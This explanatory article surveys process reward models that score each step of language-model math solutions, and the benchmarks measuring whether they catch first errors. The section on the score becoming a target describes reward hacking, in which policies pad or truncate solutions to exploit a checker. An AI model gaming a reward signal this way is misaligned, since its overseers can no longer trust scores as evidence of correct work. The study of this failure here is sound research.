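# Do step-level reward models catch early mistakes in reasoning?

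## What step-level reward models score, and what an early mistake does to the later steps

A process reward model (PRM) is a machine-learning model that scores each step of a written solution, usually a language model's solution to a mathematics problem. Language models tend to do better on such problems when they write intermediate steps before the answer, and a checker can inspect those steps. However, each step is also another place where the solution can go wrong. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) point out in *Let's Verify Step by Step* that a single logical error is enough to derail a much longer solution.

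An outcome reward model (ORM) gives one score to the whole solution rather than scoring each step, and it is trained only on whether the final answer is right. Instead of training a checker, some researchers prompt a general language model to judge the steps and call it a critic model.

A PRM is appealing because it can show where a solution failed. It is less obvious whether it does so for an early mistake, because the steps that follow may be good reasoning from a false starting point. If developers train a language model on the scores, a mistake that the PRM misses earns the same reward as correct work.

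An early mistake can be hard to notice from the later steps. Suppose someone has four boxes of 12 pens, gives away 8 pens and shares the rest equally among 5 people. Finding how many pens each person gets takes three steps: 4 × 12 = 48, 48 − 8 = 40 and 40 ÷ 5 = 8. If the first step mistakenly gives 58, the next two become 58 − 8 = 50 and 50 ÷ 5 = 10. Both are correct arithmetic, and the answer is still a whole number, so neither step looks odd.

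The step 4 × 12 = 58 is the first error, meaning the earliest wrong step. The two steps after it are accumulation errors, which are valid in themselves but rest on a wrong step. A good ORM gives this solution a low score without locating the error. A PRM should give step 1 a low score, but it has little information at that point. PRMs usually read from left to right, so a step's score depends only on its prefix, which is the question and all steps up to that point. Steps 2 and 3 therefore can't lower step 1's score. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists an exception called BiPRM, which adds a second reading from right to left so that later steps help to assess earlier ones.

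### Three uses of the scores

In best-of-N selection, the language model writes N solutions to the same problem, the PRM scores the finished solutions, and the highest-scoring one becomes the answer. The scores don't affect what the model writes.

Guided search uses the scores while the model is still writing the solutions. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (Snell et al., 2024) describes one common form, beam search. The language model samples N first steps, the PRM scores them, and the search keeps the N/M with the highest scores. The model then writes M possible next steps from each one kept, and the cycle repeats until the solutions end or reach 40 rounds. In the pens problem, suppose N = 4, M = 2, and the four first steps give 48 (score 0.95), 58 (0.9), 46 (0.2) and 16 (0.1). The search keeps 48 and 58, so half of what the model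 writes next starts from a wrong total. A low score at step 3 can't recover the compute already used on those continuations.

Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself, which is called the policy during training. The training program assigns a number, the reward, to each of the policy's outputs and makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) used a form of reinforcement learning close to guided search. They sampled 96 candidates for each step and continued from the one with the highest PRM score, then trained the policy to imitate the resulting solutions. Other methods use the step scores directly in the training update, which requires a rule for how much to reward or penalize each step (credit assignment).

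### The first human-labelled data

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind made the first broad comparison of the two kinds of feedback on a natural-language task, using GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Human annotators marked the first step with a major mistake, meaning either false information or a step the solver would have to undo to reach the right answer. This gave 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

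Feedback on steps and feedback on answers led to similar rates of wrong final answers but differed in "trace error rate", the share of right-answer solutions that contain at least one wrong step. Reinforcement learning from the same lightly prompted model left a trace error rate of 12.4% with final answers as the reward signal and 5.5% with ORM scores. A policy that first imitated human solutions and then trained against a PRM reached 3.8%. These figures are noisy. The 12.4% ranges from 2.1% to 22.8%, depending on whether two annotators had to agree on an error or one was enough.

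Training on final answers can also teach a model to judge steps. Uesato and colleagues trained their ORM on final-answer labels, and it produced a prediction after every step. Those predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but the final-answer labels only 77%. They explain that recognising a correct step is easier than working out the answer internally. They warned against generalising from this result, because in simple mathematics a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer.

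Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI then worked at a much larger scale and on harder problems, from the competition-level MATH collection. Their dataset, PRM800K, holds about 800,000 human step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. A model derived from GPT-4 wrote all the solutions. Labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for steps that were technically valid but misleading or unhelpful. The researchers mostly chose solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from their current PRM, because the PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each. In the main phase, labellers stopped at the first negative step.

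The PRM trained on these labels picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of 500 held-out problems, choosing among 1,860 solutions per problem. On recent science and competition exams, choosing among 100 solutions per problem, it reached 72.9%, against 63.8% for the ORM and 61.3% for a majority vote. These figures measure how often the final answer was right, not how often the PRM gave its low score to the step that was wrong. The team deliberately did not use reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote the solutions.

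The appendix does contain a few mistakes that the PRM missed. In one problem, Alice moves a random ball from her bag, which holds five balls of different colours, to Bob's identical bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The solution counts five ways to end with matching bags, one per colour, but overlooks that Bob has two balls of the right colour to choose from. It then divides 5 by the 30 possible outcomes to get 1/6. The division is correct given the count, and the PRM passed the whole solution. This mistake has the same structure as the one in the pens example, but the appendix cases were chosen as illustrations, so they don't show how often the PRM misses such mistakes.

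PRM800K remains in use, though it does not suit every model. Snell and colleagues found that a PRM trained on it was easy to exploit when Google's PaLM 2 wrote the solutions, even with plain best-of-N. They suspected the cause was a mismatch between PaLM 2's solutions and the GPT-4 text in the data. Human labels are also expensive, so many later PRMs learn from rollout labels, which researchers estimate by continuing a solution many times from a given step and counting how many continuations reach the right answer. *LeanPRM* (2026) instead takes its labels from the formal proof language Lean.

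### Three meanings of "this step is right"

Behind the different labelling methods lie different ideas of what a step score means, and an early mistake is where they come apart. Local validity asks whether the step follows from what stands before it, taking that as given. Prefix correctness asks whether everything up to and including this step is right. The remaining idea looks forward, to the chance of still reaching the right answer from here. The faulty pens solution gets these labels:

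| Step | Local validity | Prefix correctness | Chance of still reaching 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 12 = 58 | wrong | wrong | low, unless a later step corrects the product |
| 58 − 8 = 50 | right | wrong | low, for the same reason |
| 50 ÷ 5 = 10, given as the answer | right | wrong | none |

The last column depends on which model continues the solution. Suppose a program has a model continue eight times from the first step, 4 × 12 = 58, and in one of the eight the model goes back, multiplies again and ends with the correct answer, 8. A label that records the proportion of successes is then 0.125. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes a second convention alongside this one, in which one success is enough to label a step "right". Under that convention, the incorrect first step in this example is labeled right.

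Suppose a score above one half means "right", and a PRM gives the three steps 0.1, 0.95 and 0.95. By local validity, it makes no errors. By prefix correctness, it scores step 1 correctly but then makes two missed errors, meaning wrong steps that it scores as right. By the one-success label, its low score for step 1 is a false alarm, meaning a right step that it scores as wrong. A different PRM that gives 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 makes no errors by prefix correctness but raises two false alarms by local validity. Because the same scores can produce different error counts, a PRM's error rate means little without the definition behind the labels. Most papers call a missed error a false positive, but *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) counts a faulty prefix as the positive case, so a missed error there is a false negative and a false alarm is a false positive.

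Researchers treat the steps after a first mistake in different ways. Uesato and colleagues used prefix correctness, marking every step from the first major mistake onwards as incorrect, and *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes the same practice for automatically built data. Jia and colleagues define correctness so that later steps inherit the error, and a faulty prefix stays faulty however the solution continues. Lightman and colleagues gave no training signal beyond the first wrong step. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) did the same in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, deleting all later steps from their training data on the ground that their validity no longer matters. A PRM trained in this way hasn't been taught how to score a later step such as 58 − 8 = 50. Its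 score for that step is an extrapolation, and whether the score is high or low has to be tested by experiment.

In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain the reluctance to label later steps with the example of a solution that computes x = 2 where x should be 3 and then applies valid algebra to the wrong value. They consider the correctness of those later steps hard to determine. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) adds the reverse case, in which a wrong procedure after the mistake happens to produce the right numbers. Local validity and prefix correctness can disagree only after the first error, so the position of that error is a good target for a benchmark. The forward-looking reading can differ from the other two at any step, because a sound opening to a very hard problem may still rarely lead to the right answer.

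Researchers also use the term PRM loosely. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, note that some authors define PRMs by whether a step is correct and others by the chance of eventual success. Zhang and colleagues would reserve the term for models that score correctness and call the others value models. They argue that training on rollout labels introduces estimates of eventual success into models that people use to judge whether steps are correct.

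### From step scores to one score

To choose between whole solutions, a program has to combine each solution's step scores into a single number. The rule for combining them is called the aggregation, and it determines whether an early low score affects that number. The scores below are invented for the pens example.

| Solution and step scores | Minimum | Product | Mean | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
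| Answer 10, mistake caught: 0.1, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Answer 10, caught and carried forward: 0.1, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0003 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Answer 10, caught late: 0.9, 0.95, 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| Answer 10, missed: 0.9, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Answer 8, correct: 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

In the first row, the PRM catches the mistake at step 1, but the last-step rule ignores that low score, so the faulty solution ties with the correct one. The mean dilutes the low score. In a 20-step solution, one score of 0.1 and nineteen of 0.95 average 0.91. The minimum and product still reflect the early mistake, however long the solution is. They also treat a late catch much like an early one, which is harmless in best-of-N but not in a search that has already used its compute on the wrong branch.

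There is a probabilistic argument for the product. Lightman and colleagues define a solution's score as the probability that every step is correct. If each step score is the probability that the step is correct given that all earlier ones are, multiplying them gives exactly that. The same reading yields a probability for the place of the first error, in the form that Gadetsky and colleagues use for training. With r₁, r₂ and so on as the step scores, the probability that the first error is at step j is

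P(first error at j) = r₁ × r₂ × … × rⱼ₋₁ × (1 − rⱼ).

If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that all earlier steps are, scores of 0.1, 0.95 and 0.95 imply a 90% chance that the first error is at step 1, about a 0.5% chance for each later step, and a 9% chance that there is no error. Scores of 0.9, 0.95 and 0.95 imply an 81% chance of no error. If each score is instead the probability that every step so far is correct, the last score alone is the probability that the whole solution is correct, and multiplying the scores counts the same uncertainty several times.

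Zhang and colleagues argue that the last-step rule should also be used for scores that estimate future success, because the final estimate takes in the whole solution and the earlier ones are not independent of it. Their experiments support this. The last-step score selected better answers than the product or minimum for PRMs trained on rollout labels, while the order was reversed for PRMs trained on labels from humans or a language-model judge. Snell and colleagues, whose PRM also learned from rollouts, likewise got their best results from the last step. But such a last-step score is close to a verdict on the final answer. The pens solution may well get a low score because 10 looks wrong, without any sign that the multiplication was at fault.

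Even when a solution's score is its lowest step score, a late step can determine the result. Zhang and colleagues found that in four openly available PRMs, the lowest score fell on the final step in more than 40% of solutions. They interpret this as a shift from scoring the process towards scoring the outcome.

The choice between minimum and product matters less. In tests by Lightman and colleagues, the product selected right answers for 78.2% of problems and the minimum for 77.6%. The product slightly penalises longer solutions, as they note, so a short solution with a missed mistake can beat a longer correct one. For example, the faulty three-step pens solution scores 0.81, while a correct five-step solution with every step scored 0.95 gets only 0.77.

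### When the score becomes a target

In best-of-N sampling, a missed mistake leads to one wrong answer. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of whatever scored well, so the same miss can also affect future answers. In reward hacking, a policy's score rises without the policy doing the task better. This involves no intention, because training strengthens whatever text features go with a high score, and some of them may have nothing to do with correctness.

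A strong search can exploit a PRM in the same way without any training. Snell and colleagues found that beam search became less accurate on easy problems as they allowed it more samples. Some high-scoring solutions were padded with repetitive steps at the end, and others were only one or two steps long. In reinforcement learning, Gadetsky and colleagues report rapid reward hacking against a PRM trained on human labels. They also report some reward hacking, but less, against a PRM they trained without labels.

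Neither result isolates early mistakes. The idea that a policy could learn to start with a confident mistake and reason smoothly from it is an inference from how the training works. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* by Bista (2026) warns more generally that a policy rewarded for plausible-looking steps may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty automatic checkers in reinforcement learning, concludes that the harm depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce the error. Wrong answers that the checker reliably accepted led to plateaus or collapse, while random errors mostly slowed learning. If the same holds for PRMs, occasionally accepting 4 × 12 = 58 would do little damage, but a PRM that accepts any first step as long as the later steps are consistent with it would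 be a much more serious problem.

### Planted and natural errors

To test whether a PRM gives an early mistake a low score, an experimenter needs solutions in which the mistake's location is certain. A planted error, like the 58 above, is inserted on purpose into a correct solution, so its location is known and the original solution serves as a control. If the PRM scores 4 × 12 = 48 at 0.95 and 4 × 12 = 58 at 0.9, with everything else equal, it has barely responded to the mistake. The experimenter can also plant the same error at step 1 or at step 10 and compare the scores.

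Natural errors are those that a language model makes while solving a problem. These are the errors a PRM has to catch in use, and the model tends to justify them fluently. But someone has to find them first. Even on grade-school problems, Uesato and colleagues discarded about a fifth of their annotations because annotators agreed too little or had flagged the problem as ambiguous. *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (2025) uses both natural and deliberate errors. Its main results come from deliberately corrupted reasoning, where the truth of each step is certain, and it then tests errors that a small language model made unprompted, as the more realistic setting.

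A planted error can also be too easy to detect. If the experimenter writes 58 in step 1 and leaves the second step as 48 − 8 = 40, the solution contradicts itself, and a PRM can respond to the contradiction without checking the multiplication. The test resembles a model's own mistake only when the later steps follow from the 58. Even then, planted errors may be easier to catch than the model's own. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) reports an experiment on systems that turn questions into database queries. The researchers planted 480 errors of eight kinds in answers labelled correct. Where the error changed the query, they ran the broken query and had the model rewrite its answer to match the new result. For the kinds of error that a language-model judge had to detect, 70% to 90% of the faulty answers were withheld on the basis of the confidence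 score, compared with only 43.7% of the wrong answers that the model had produced on its own.

Part of that difference is an artefact, because the score already withheld between a third and two-fifths of the same answers before they contained planted errors. But of the answers it had let through, it withheld 70% to 91% after an error was planted. These scores were for whole answers about databases, so the gap may be a different size for PRMs on mathematics. Still, a high detection rate on planted errors is weak evidence that a PRM would find the same share of a model's own errors.

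## ProcessBench: finding the first mistake in solutions that models wrote

Many papers on PRMs report a score on ProcessBench, a benchmark of natural errors that Zheng and colleagues released in 2024. It contains 3,400 step-by-step solutions to math problems. For each solution, a model must identify the earliest wrong step or mark every step as correct.

One problem is to find the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. A small language model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, correctly reduced 568° to 208° in its second step. In the third, it used the rule cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which has the wrong sign, and got −28°. In the fourth, it applied a true rule, that an angle and its negative have the same cosine, and got 28°. The correct answer is 152. The fourth step is an accumulation error like those in the pens example, but it follows from a mistake the model made itself rather than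 one that was planted.

### Building the benchmark

ProcessBench contains 400 solutions to problems from GSM8K and 1,000 each from MATH and two Olympiad-level collections, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions. From each collection, Zheng and colleagues chose equal numbers with right and wrong final answers. They also had a language model redraw the step boundaries, because some solutions started a new step after every line and others put several arguments in one paragraph.

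Annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics then looked for the earliest mistake, using a reference solution. They could count an unjustified or incomplete step as a mistake, as well as a wrong calculation. Three annotators read each solution. If they disagreed, the team added a fourth and then a fifth until three gave the same verdict, and it discarded the solution if no three agreed. The team discarded about 30% of solutions in all. Disagreement was most common on hard, faulty solutions. The first three annotators agreed on 47.8% of the retained faulty Omni-MATH solutions, compared with 95.9% of the retained correct GSM8K ones. The benchmark includes only errors that experts could agree on, so it is probably somewhat easier than the full range of natural errors would be.

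The finished set has 2,221 faulty solutions and 1,179 correct ones. Faulty solutions outnumber correct ones because 521 of the 1,700 solutions with a right final answer contained a wrong step. The share of right-answer solutions with a wrong step rises with difficulty, from 3.5% on GSM8K to 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. Uesato and colleagues had warned that wrong steps seldom lead to right answers in simple mathematics, and the GSM8K figure supports this. On Olympiad problems, a checker that checks only the final answer would approve many faulty solutions. These rates are for open models from 2024, and newer models may differ.

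### The F1 score

Zheng and colleagues compute two accuracies for each collection. One is the share of faulty solutions in which the model names exactly the right step, and the other is the share of correct solutions that it approves. The headline figure, F1, is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × (accuracy on faulty × accuracy on correct) / (accuracy on faulty + accuracy on correct).

A model with accuracies of 0.40 and 0.90 has an F1 of 0.72 / 1.30, or about 0.55, where an ordinary average would give 0.65. A model that approves everything has an accuracy of 0 on faulty solutions and 1 on correct ones, so its F1 is 0 rather than 0.5. A model that rejects nearly everything also scores low. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct named the right step in 41.9% of faulty MATH solutions but approved only 2.7% of correct ones, for an F1 of 5.1 on the percentage scale that most papers use.

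Models with similar F1 scores can behave quite differently. On OlympiadBench, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 51.4 and a PRM that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K scored 50.7. GPT-4o located 45.8% of the first errors and approved 58.4% of the correct solutions, while the PRM located 35.7% and approved 87.3%. The PRM is therefore the worse choice for someone worried about missed errors.

### The first results, from 2024

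The table gives F1 scores for three PRMs and three general models that Zheng and colleagues prompted as critics. It also gives the two accuracies on Omni-MATH, the hardest collection for most of these models.

| Model | GSM8K F1 | Omni-MATH F1 | Average F1, all four | Omni-MATH: errors located | Omni-MATH: correct solutions approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd (PRM) | 47.9 | 23.8 | 31.5 | 14.2% | 73.0% |
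| Skywork-PRM-7B (PRM) | 70.8 | 21.0 | 42.1 | 14.0% | 41.9% |
| PRM trained on PRM800K | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 29.8% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o (critic) | 79.2 | 53.5 | 61.9 | 45.2% | 65.6% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview (critic) | 88.0 | 61.3 | 71.5 | 55.7% | 68.0% |
| o1-mini (critic) | 93.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 | 74.8% | 91.7% |

All of them did worse on harder problems, but the PRMs declined most. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that a method using only step position could locate at most about 19% of first errors on GSM8K and MATH and 22.5% on Omni-MATH. Math-Shepherd, which was trained on rollout labels, located fewer: 18.0% on MATH and 14.2% on Omni-MATH. The comparison is slightly unfair to Math-Shepherd, because the position-only method is given only faulty solutions, while Math-Shepherd must also detect whether a solution contains an error.

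Zheng and colleagues suggest that the critics did better because they can reason at length before giving a verdict. The two strongest critics, QwQ-32B-Preview and o1-mini, were reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

### Scores in 2026

Two years later, the gap between PRMs and general models has narrowed considerably. *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the best scores for PRMs that output a number per step, and also tests recent general models. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) compares PRMs that write out their checking before judging a step.

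| Kind of model | Model | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| PRM, number per step | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 |
| PRM, number per step | Universal-PRM-7B | 77.8 |
| PRM that writes out its checking | GPRM-14B | 75.8 |
| PRM that writes out its checking | GenPRM-7B | 74.3 |
| General model, extended reasoning on | Gemini-3.8-flash | 84.4 |
| General model, extended reasoning on | DeepSeek-v3.2 | 81.0 |
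| General model, extended reasoning on | GPT-5.5 | 80.1 |

The two leading PRMs of the first kind both date from 2025. Newer ones mostly aim to do well with less data or a smaller model. The PRM in *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (Pala, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) scored 69.5 after training on about 400,000 solutions, while a Qwen PRM of the same size scored 73.5 with more than three times as many. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reached 65.8 with a smaller model trained on a fifth of PRM800K and a larger set of final-answer labels.

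Gan and colleagues also trained a version on final-answer labels alone. It scored almost as well as the full version in best-of-N selection (74.2% against 74.4%) but 9.6 points lower on ProcessBench. A PRM can evidently become good at picking right answers without becoming equally good at finding mistakes.

Some PRMs also no longer score lower on harder problems. GPRM-14B scored 74.7 on GSM8K and 75.3 on Omni-MATH. It located 72.5% of the first errors on Omni-MATH, compared with 29.8% for the 2024 PRM trained on PRM800K. Oddly, GPRM-14B located only 62.3% of the first errors on GSM8K, which consists of grade-school problems.

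None of the 2026 scores in the table reaches the 87.9 that Zheng and colleagues recorded for o1-mini in 2024. The newer models are unlikely to be worse at checking mathematics. Scores depend heavily on how researchers run the test, which probably explains part of the gap. QwQ-32B-Preview scored 71.5 by majority vote over eight attempts, but its four scores average only 49.1 with one deterministic attempt. Llama-3.3-70B scored 58.0 in the original paper and 52.6 in the tests by Sun and colleagues. For a PRM that outputs a number, researchers also have to choose the threshold below which a step counts as wrong. Zheng and colleagues set it using GSM8K, while Jia and colleagues used MATH.

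Wrong labels could also lower the best models' scores. A model gets no credit for finding a real mistake that comes before the step the annotators marked. None of these papers measures how often that happens.

ProcessBench still separates weak checkers from strong ones, but it is little help in ranking the strongest, because differences of a few points between them are no larger than differences between two papers' tests of similar models. In *LeanPRM*, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 79.5 before any training as a checker, and training changed that score by at most 0.4 points. Sun and colleagues got 75.7 from a Qwen3 model of the same size with extended reasoning on and 59.3 with it off.

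### Harder solutions, same task

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) sets the same task on 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote to recent Olympiad-level problems. Most of the problems ask for a proof or another open-ended response, so a checker can't rely on recognising the final answer. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 37.3, down from 78.3 on ProcessBench, and Universal-PRM-7B scored 26.0. GPT-5 had the highest score, 69.7, compared with 52.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

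The researchers also asked the critics to judge every step, and the weaker critics approved nearly every one. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general claim but proved it for only one input. The annotators marked the step wrong, but the open model Seed-OSS-36B accepted it without mentioning the gap. Mistakes by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three solvers, were the easiest to catch. This suggests that ProcessBench, whose solutions come from much weaker models, overstates how well a PRM would check solutions from current models.

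Strong general models still differed in their scores on Hard2Verify in 2026. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used Hard2Verify rather than ProcessBench because ProcessBench's solutions are short, and scored models on every step. GPT-5.4 scored 83.9, Claude Opus 4.6 73.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 69.5. Opus was usually right when it flagged a step as wrong, but it missed 37.5% of the wrong steps.

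Changing the subject has a similar effect to raising the difficulty. Sun and colleagues built LSR-Ben from 3,595 solutions to science and logic problems, again with the first error marked by hand. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B averaged 37.4 on this benchmark, and Gemini-3.8-flash averaged 63.8.

### What an exact-location score leaves out

In the cosine problem, a PRM gets the point only if its first low score is on the third step. It gets no credit for flagging the fourth step instead or for approving the whole solution, although flagging an error late can be harmless in best-of-N. Locating the first error exactly is hard even for strong models. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents that use tools, the best model judged 81.6% of steps correctly but located the first error in only 65.8% of cases.

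On LSR-Ben, Sun and colleagues found that the four best PRMs flagged a step too early in 22.7% of faulty solutions on average and approved the first wrong step in 52.7%, whether or not they flagged a later one. For the four best general models, without extended reasoning, the figures were 28.6% and 26.6%. GPT-5.5 flagged a step too early most often, in 41.7% of cases. So at least outside mathematics, PRMs typically fail by missing the first error, while general models miss it about as often as they flag a step too early.

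Zhang, Jiao and colleagues distinguish first errors that a PRM places at the wrong step from those it misses entirely. Without access to later steps, a PRM located 49.2% of first errors, misplaced 37.6% and missed 13.2%. With the rest of the solution included, the misplaced share fell to 15.7%. They attribute the drop largely to exploratory detours, which look like mistakes until a later step uses them. This is some evidence that judging a step without the later ones lowers a PRM's accuracy. Providing those steps takes a lot of computation in guided search, because the model has to generate them first.

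The score also ignores everything after the first flagged step. In the pens example, a PRM that gives scores of 0.1, 0.95, 0.95 gets the same credit as one that gives 0.1, 0.05, 0.05, although only the first rates the later steps as correct. ProcessBench has no labels for those steps, so researchers who want to use them have to add their own. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) counts every step after the first error as wrong, and concedes that this may not match how reasoning unfolds. Hard2Verify's annotators labeled every step, and marked a step wrong if it derived from an earlier mistake.

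Zheng and colleagues report only where the first errors fall, not whether early ones are harder to catch than late ones. Many occur early, in the first four steps on GSM8K and MATH and between the second and sixth on the Olympiad collections. A PRM that locates few first errors must therefore be failing to locate many early ones. But faulty solutions average only five to nine steps, so there is often little later reasoning that could obscure a mistake.

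Splitting the existing scores by position wouldn't give a fair comparison either, because they require a model to find the exact location of the first error, which is easier when the error comes early. A PRM that wrongly flags 5% of correct steps can't raise a false alarm before an error at step 1, but it has a 30% chance of raising one before an error at step 8. A fair comparison has to score only the judgement of the wrong step. *PRMBench* (2025) does this with planted errors, and found that PRMs did gradually better the later the error came, while proprietary general models did about equally well at every position. In *MPBench* (2025), which covers problems with images as well as text, position made less difference to the judging of single steps, though some models again did better on later ones.

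## PRMBench and Socratic-PRMBench: mistakes planted in correct solutions

Planting errors removes the need for experts to find them. *PRMBench* (early 2025) starts from fully correct solutions in PRM800K, each of which GPT-4o rewrote to contain a given kind of error. GPT-4o also listed the steps it had made wrong, and these lists became the labels. The benchmark has 6,216 items with 83,456 step labels. Five volunteers checked a tenth of the items and accepted just over 92% of the edits as plausible examples of the intended error, so up to 8% may be faulty.

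One problem gives the price of a scoop of gelato as 1,200 lire in Italy and $1.50 in the United States, and asks how many dollars 1,000,000 lire are worth at that rate. The original solution divides 1.50 by 1,200 to get 0.00125, then multiplies by 1,000,000 to get $1,250. GPT-4o turned it into three items:

| Kind of error | What GPT-4o changed | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Two new steps repeat the division and the multiplication | $1,250 (still right) |
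| Factual error | A new step adds a 10% transaction fee that the problem doesn't mention | $1,375 |
| Confidently worded error | A new step near the end "corrects" the product to 12,500 | $12,500 |

GPT-4o planted five other kinds of error: circular arguments, contradictions between steps, rules applied outside the setting where they hold, missing conditions, and statements that look right but contain a subtle change. A ninth category contains 165 alternative correct solutions, which test only for false alarms.

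### Accuracy on right and wrong steps

The table shows how often six of the 25 tested models accepted the right steps and flagged the wrong ones. The fourth column counts only the first error in each solution.

| Model | Right steps accepted | Wrong steps flagged | First errors flagged | PRMScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonEval-7B (PRM) | 95.5% | 21.2% | 30.3% | 60.1 |
| RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B (PRM) | 95.0% | 13.0% | 17.0% | 54.2 |
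| Math-Shepherd (PRM) | 51.5% | 61.1% | 54.6% | 47.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (PRM) | 93.8% | 38.7% | 48.5% | 68.2 |
| GPT-4o (critic) | 82.9% | 58.2% | 64.4% | 66.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (critic) | 89.0% | 49.8% | 57.0% | 68.8 |

Most of the PRMs in the table mark almost every step as correct, whether it is or not. RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B misses 87 of every 100 wrong steps. GPT-4o catches more than half of them, but it also wrongly flags about one in six correct steps. Its figures need some caution because GPT-4o also wrote the errors.

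Five of these six models flag first errors more often than wrong steps overall, so later wrong steps must be harder for them to catch. Math-Shepherd flags first errors less often than wrong steps overall. It learned from rollout labels, and a PRM that estimates the chance of success might well react more to a mistake's consequences than to the mistake itself.

The last column, PRMScore, is the average of two F1 scores, one for wrong steps and one for right steps. Each is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's verdicts of that kind that are correct) and recall (the share of steps of that kind that it identifies). Because only about 16% of the steps are wrong, a model that approves every step scores about 46, and one that guesses at random scores about 43. *PRMBench* puts random guessing at 50 and concludes that some PRMs do worse than chance. Against a baseline of 43, Math-Shepherd's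 47.0 is slightly better than chance, though hardly useful.

The best model scored 68.8, compared with 83.8 for people. The human score comes from three volunteers who worked on a sample of 450 items. Each volunteer covered three of the nine categories, so each category's result depends on one person. A score above 83.8 is possible, and some of the disagreement between the volunteers and the labels may come from faulty labels rather than the volunteers' mistakes.

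Redundant steps also count as wrong. The repeated division in the lire problem is correct, so a PRM that scores correctness should accept it. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B flagged only 5.4% of redundant steps, but between 50.6% and 64.1% of wrong steps in the four categories that cover false or contradictory statements. Its overall 38.7% therefore understates how well it detects actual mistakes.

The results also depend on the threshold researchers choose. *PRMBench* gives two incompatible sets of figures for Skywork-PRM-7B. In one, the model accepts 30.1% of correct steps and flags 79.7% of wrong ones. In the other, it accepts 88.5% and flags 42.7%. Different thresholds most likely explain the discrepancy.

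### Confidently worded errors

Errors stated with unwarranted certainty were the easiest for many PRMs to catch. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B flagged 64.1% of the wrong steps in this category, and Math-Shepherd flagged 75.1%.

The benchmark can't show whether a confident tone makes errors easier to detect, because it has no neutral version of the same errors. In the lire problem, the confident step changes 1,250 to 12,500 after an earlier step gave the right product. A PRM can respond to that contradiction whatever the wording. Isolating the effect of tone requires adding confidence markers to otherwise unchanged reasoning, as a later study of attacks on PRMs did.

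### Finding errors and picking answers

The researchers also tested whether PRMs that find more errors choose correct answers more often. QwQ-32B-Preview wrote eight solutions to each problem, and each PRM chose the one with the highest product of step scores. Across seven PRMs and two collections of problems, the correlation between PRMScore and the accuracy of the chosen answers was −0.05 (Somers' D, which runs from −1 to 1). When two PRMs were compared, the one with the higher PRMScore was about as likely to have the lower accuracy as the higher.

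This is weak evidence that the two abilities are unrelated. The seven PRMs selected answers almost equally well, averaging between 72.7% and 75.1% accuracy, so small chance differences could reorder them. A fuller comparison in the same paper, with 13 PRMs and four collections, gives 0.28. Still, Math-Shepherd scored 18.5 points lower than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on PRMBench but was slightly more accurate at selecting answers (74.3% against 73.4%). Best-of-N accuracy is evidently a poor guide to whether a PRM detects mistakes. PRISM, a later study that reuses PRMBench, examines more directly how missed mistakes affect answer selection.

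A similar benchmark for problems with images shows a much stronger link between a model's score and the gain from using that model to select answers. *Benchmarking Fine-Grained Error Detection in Multimodal Reasoning* (Chan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.86. However, the models tested ranged from small to very large, and larger models may do better at both tasks because they are more capable overall.

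### Newer scores

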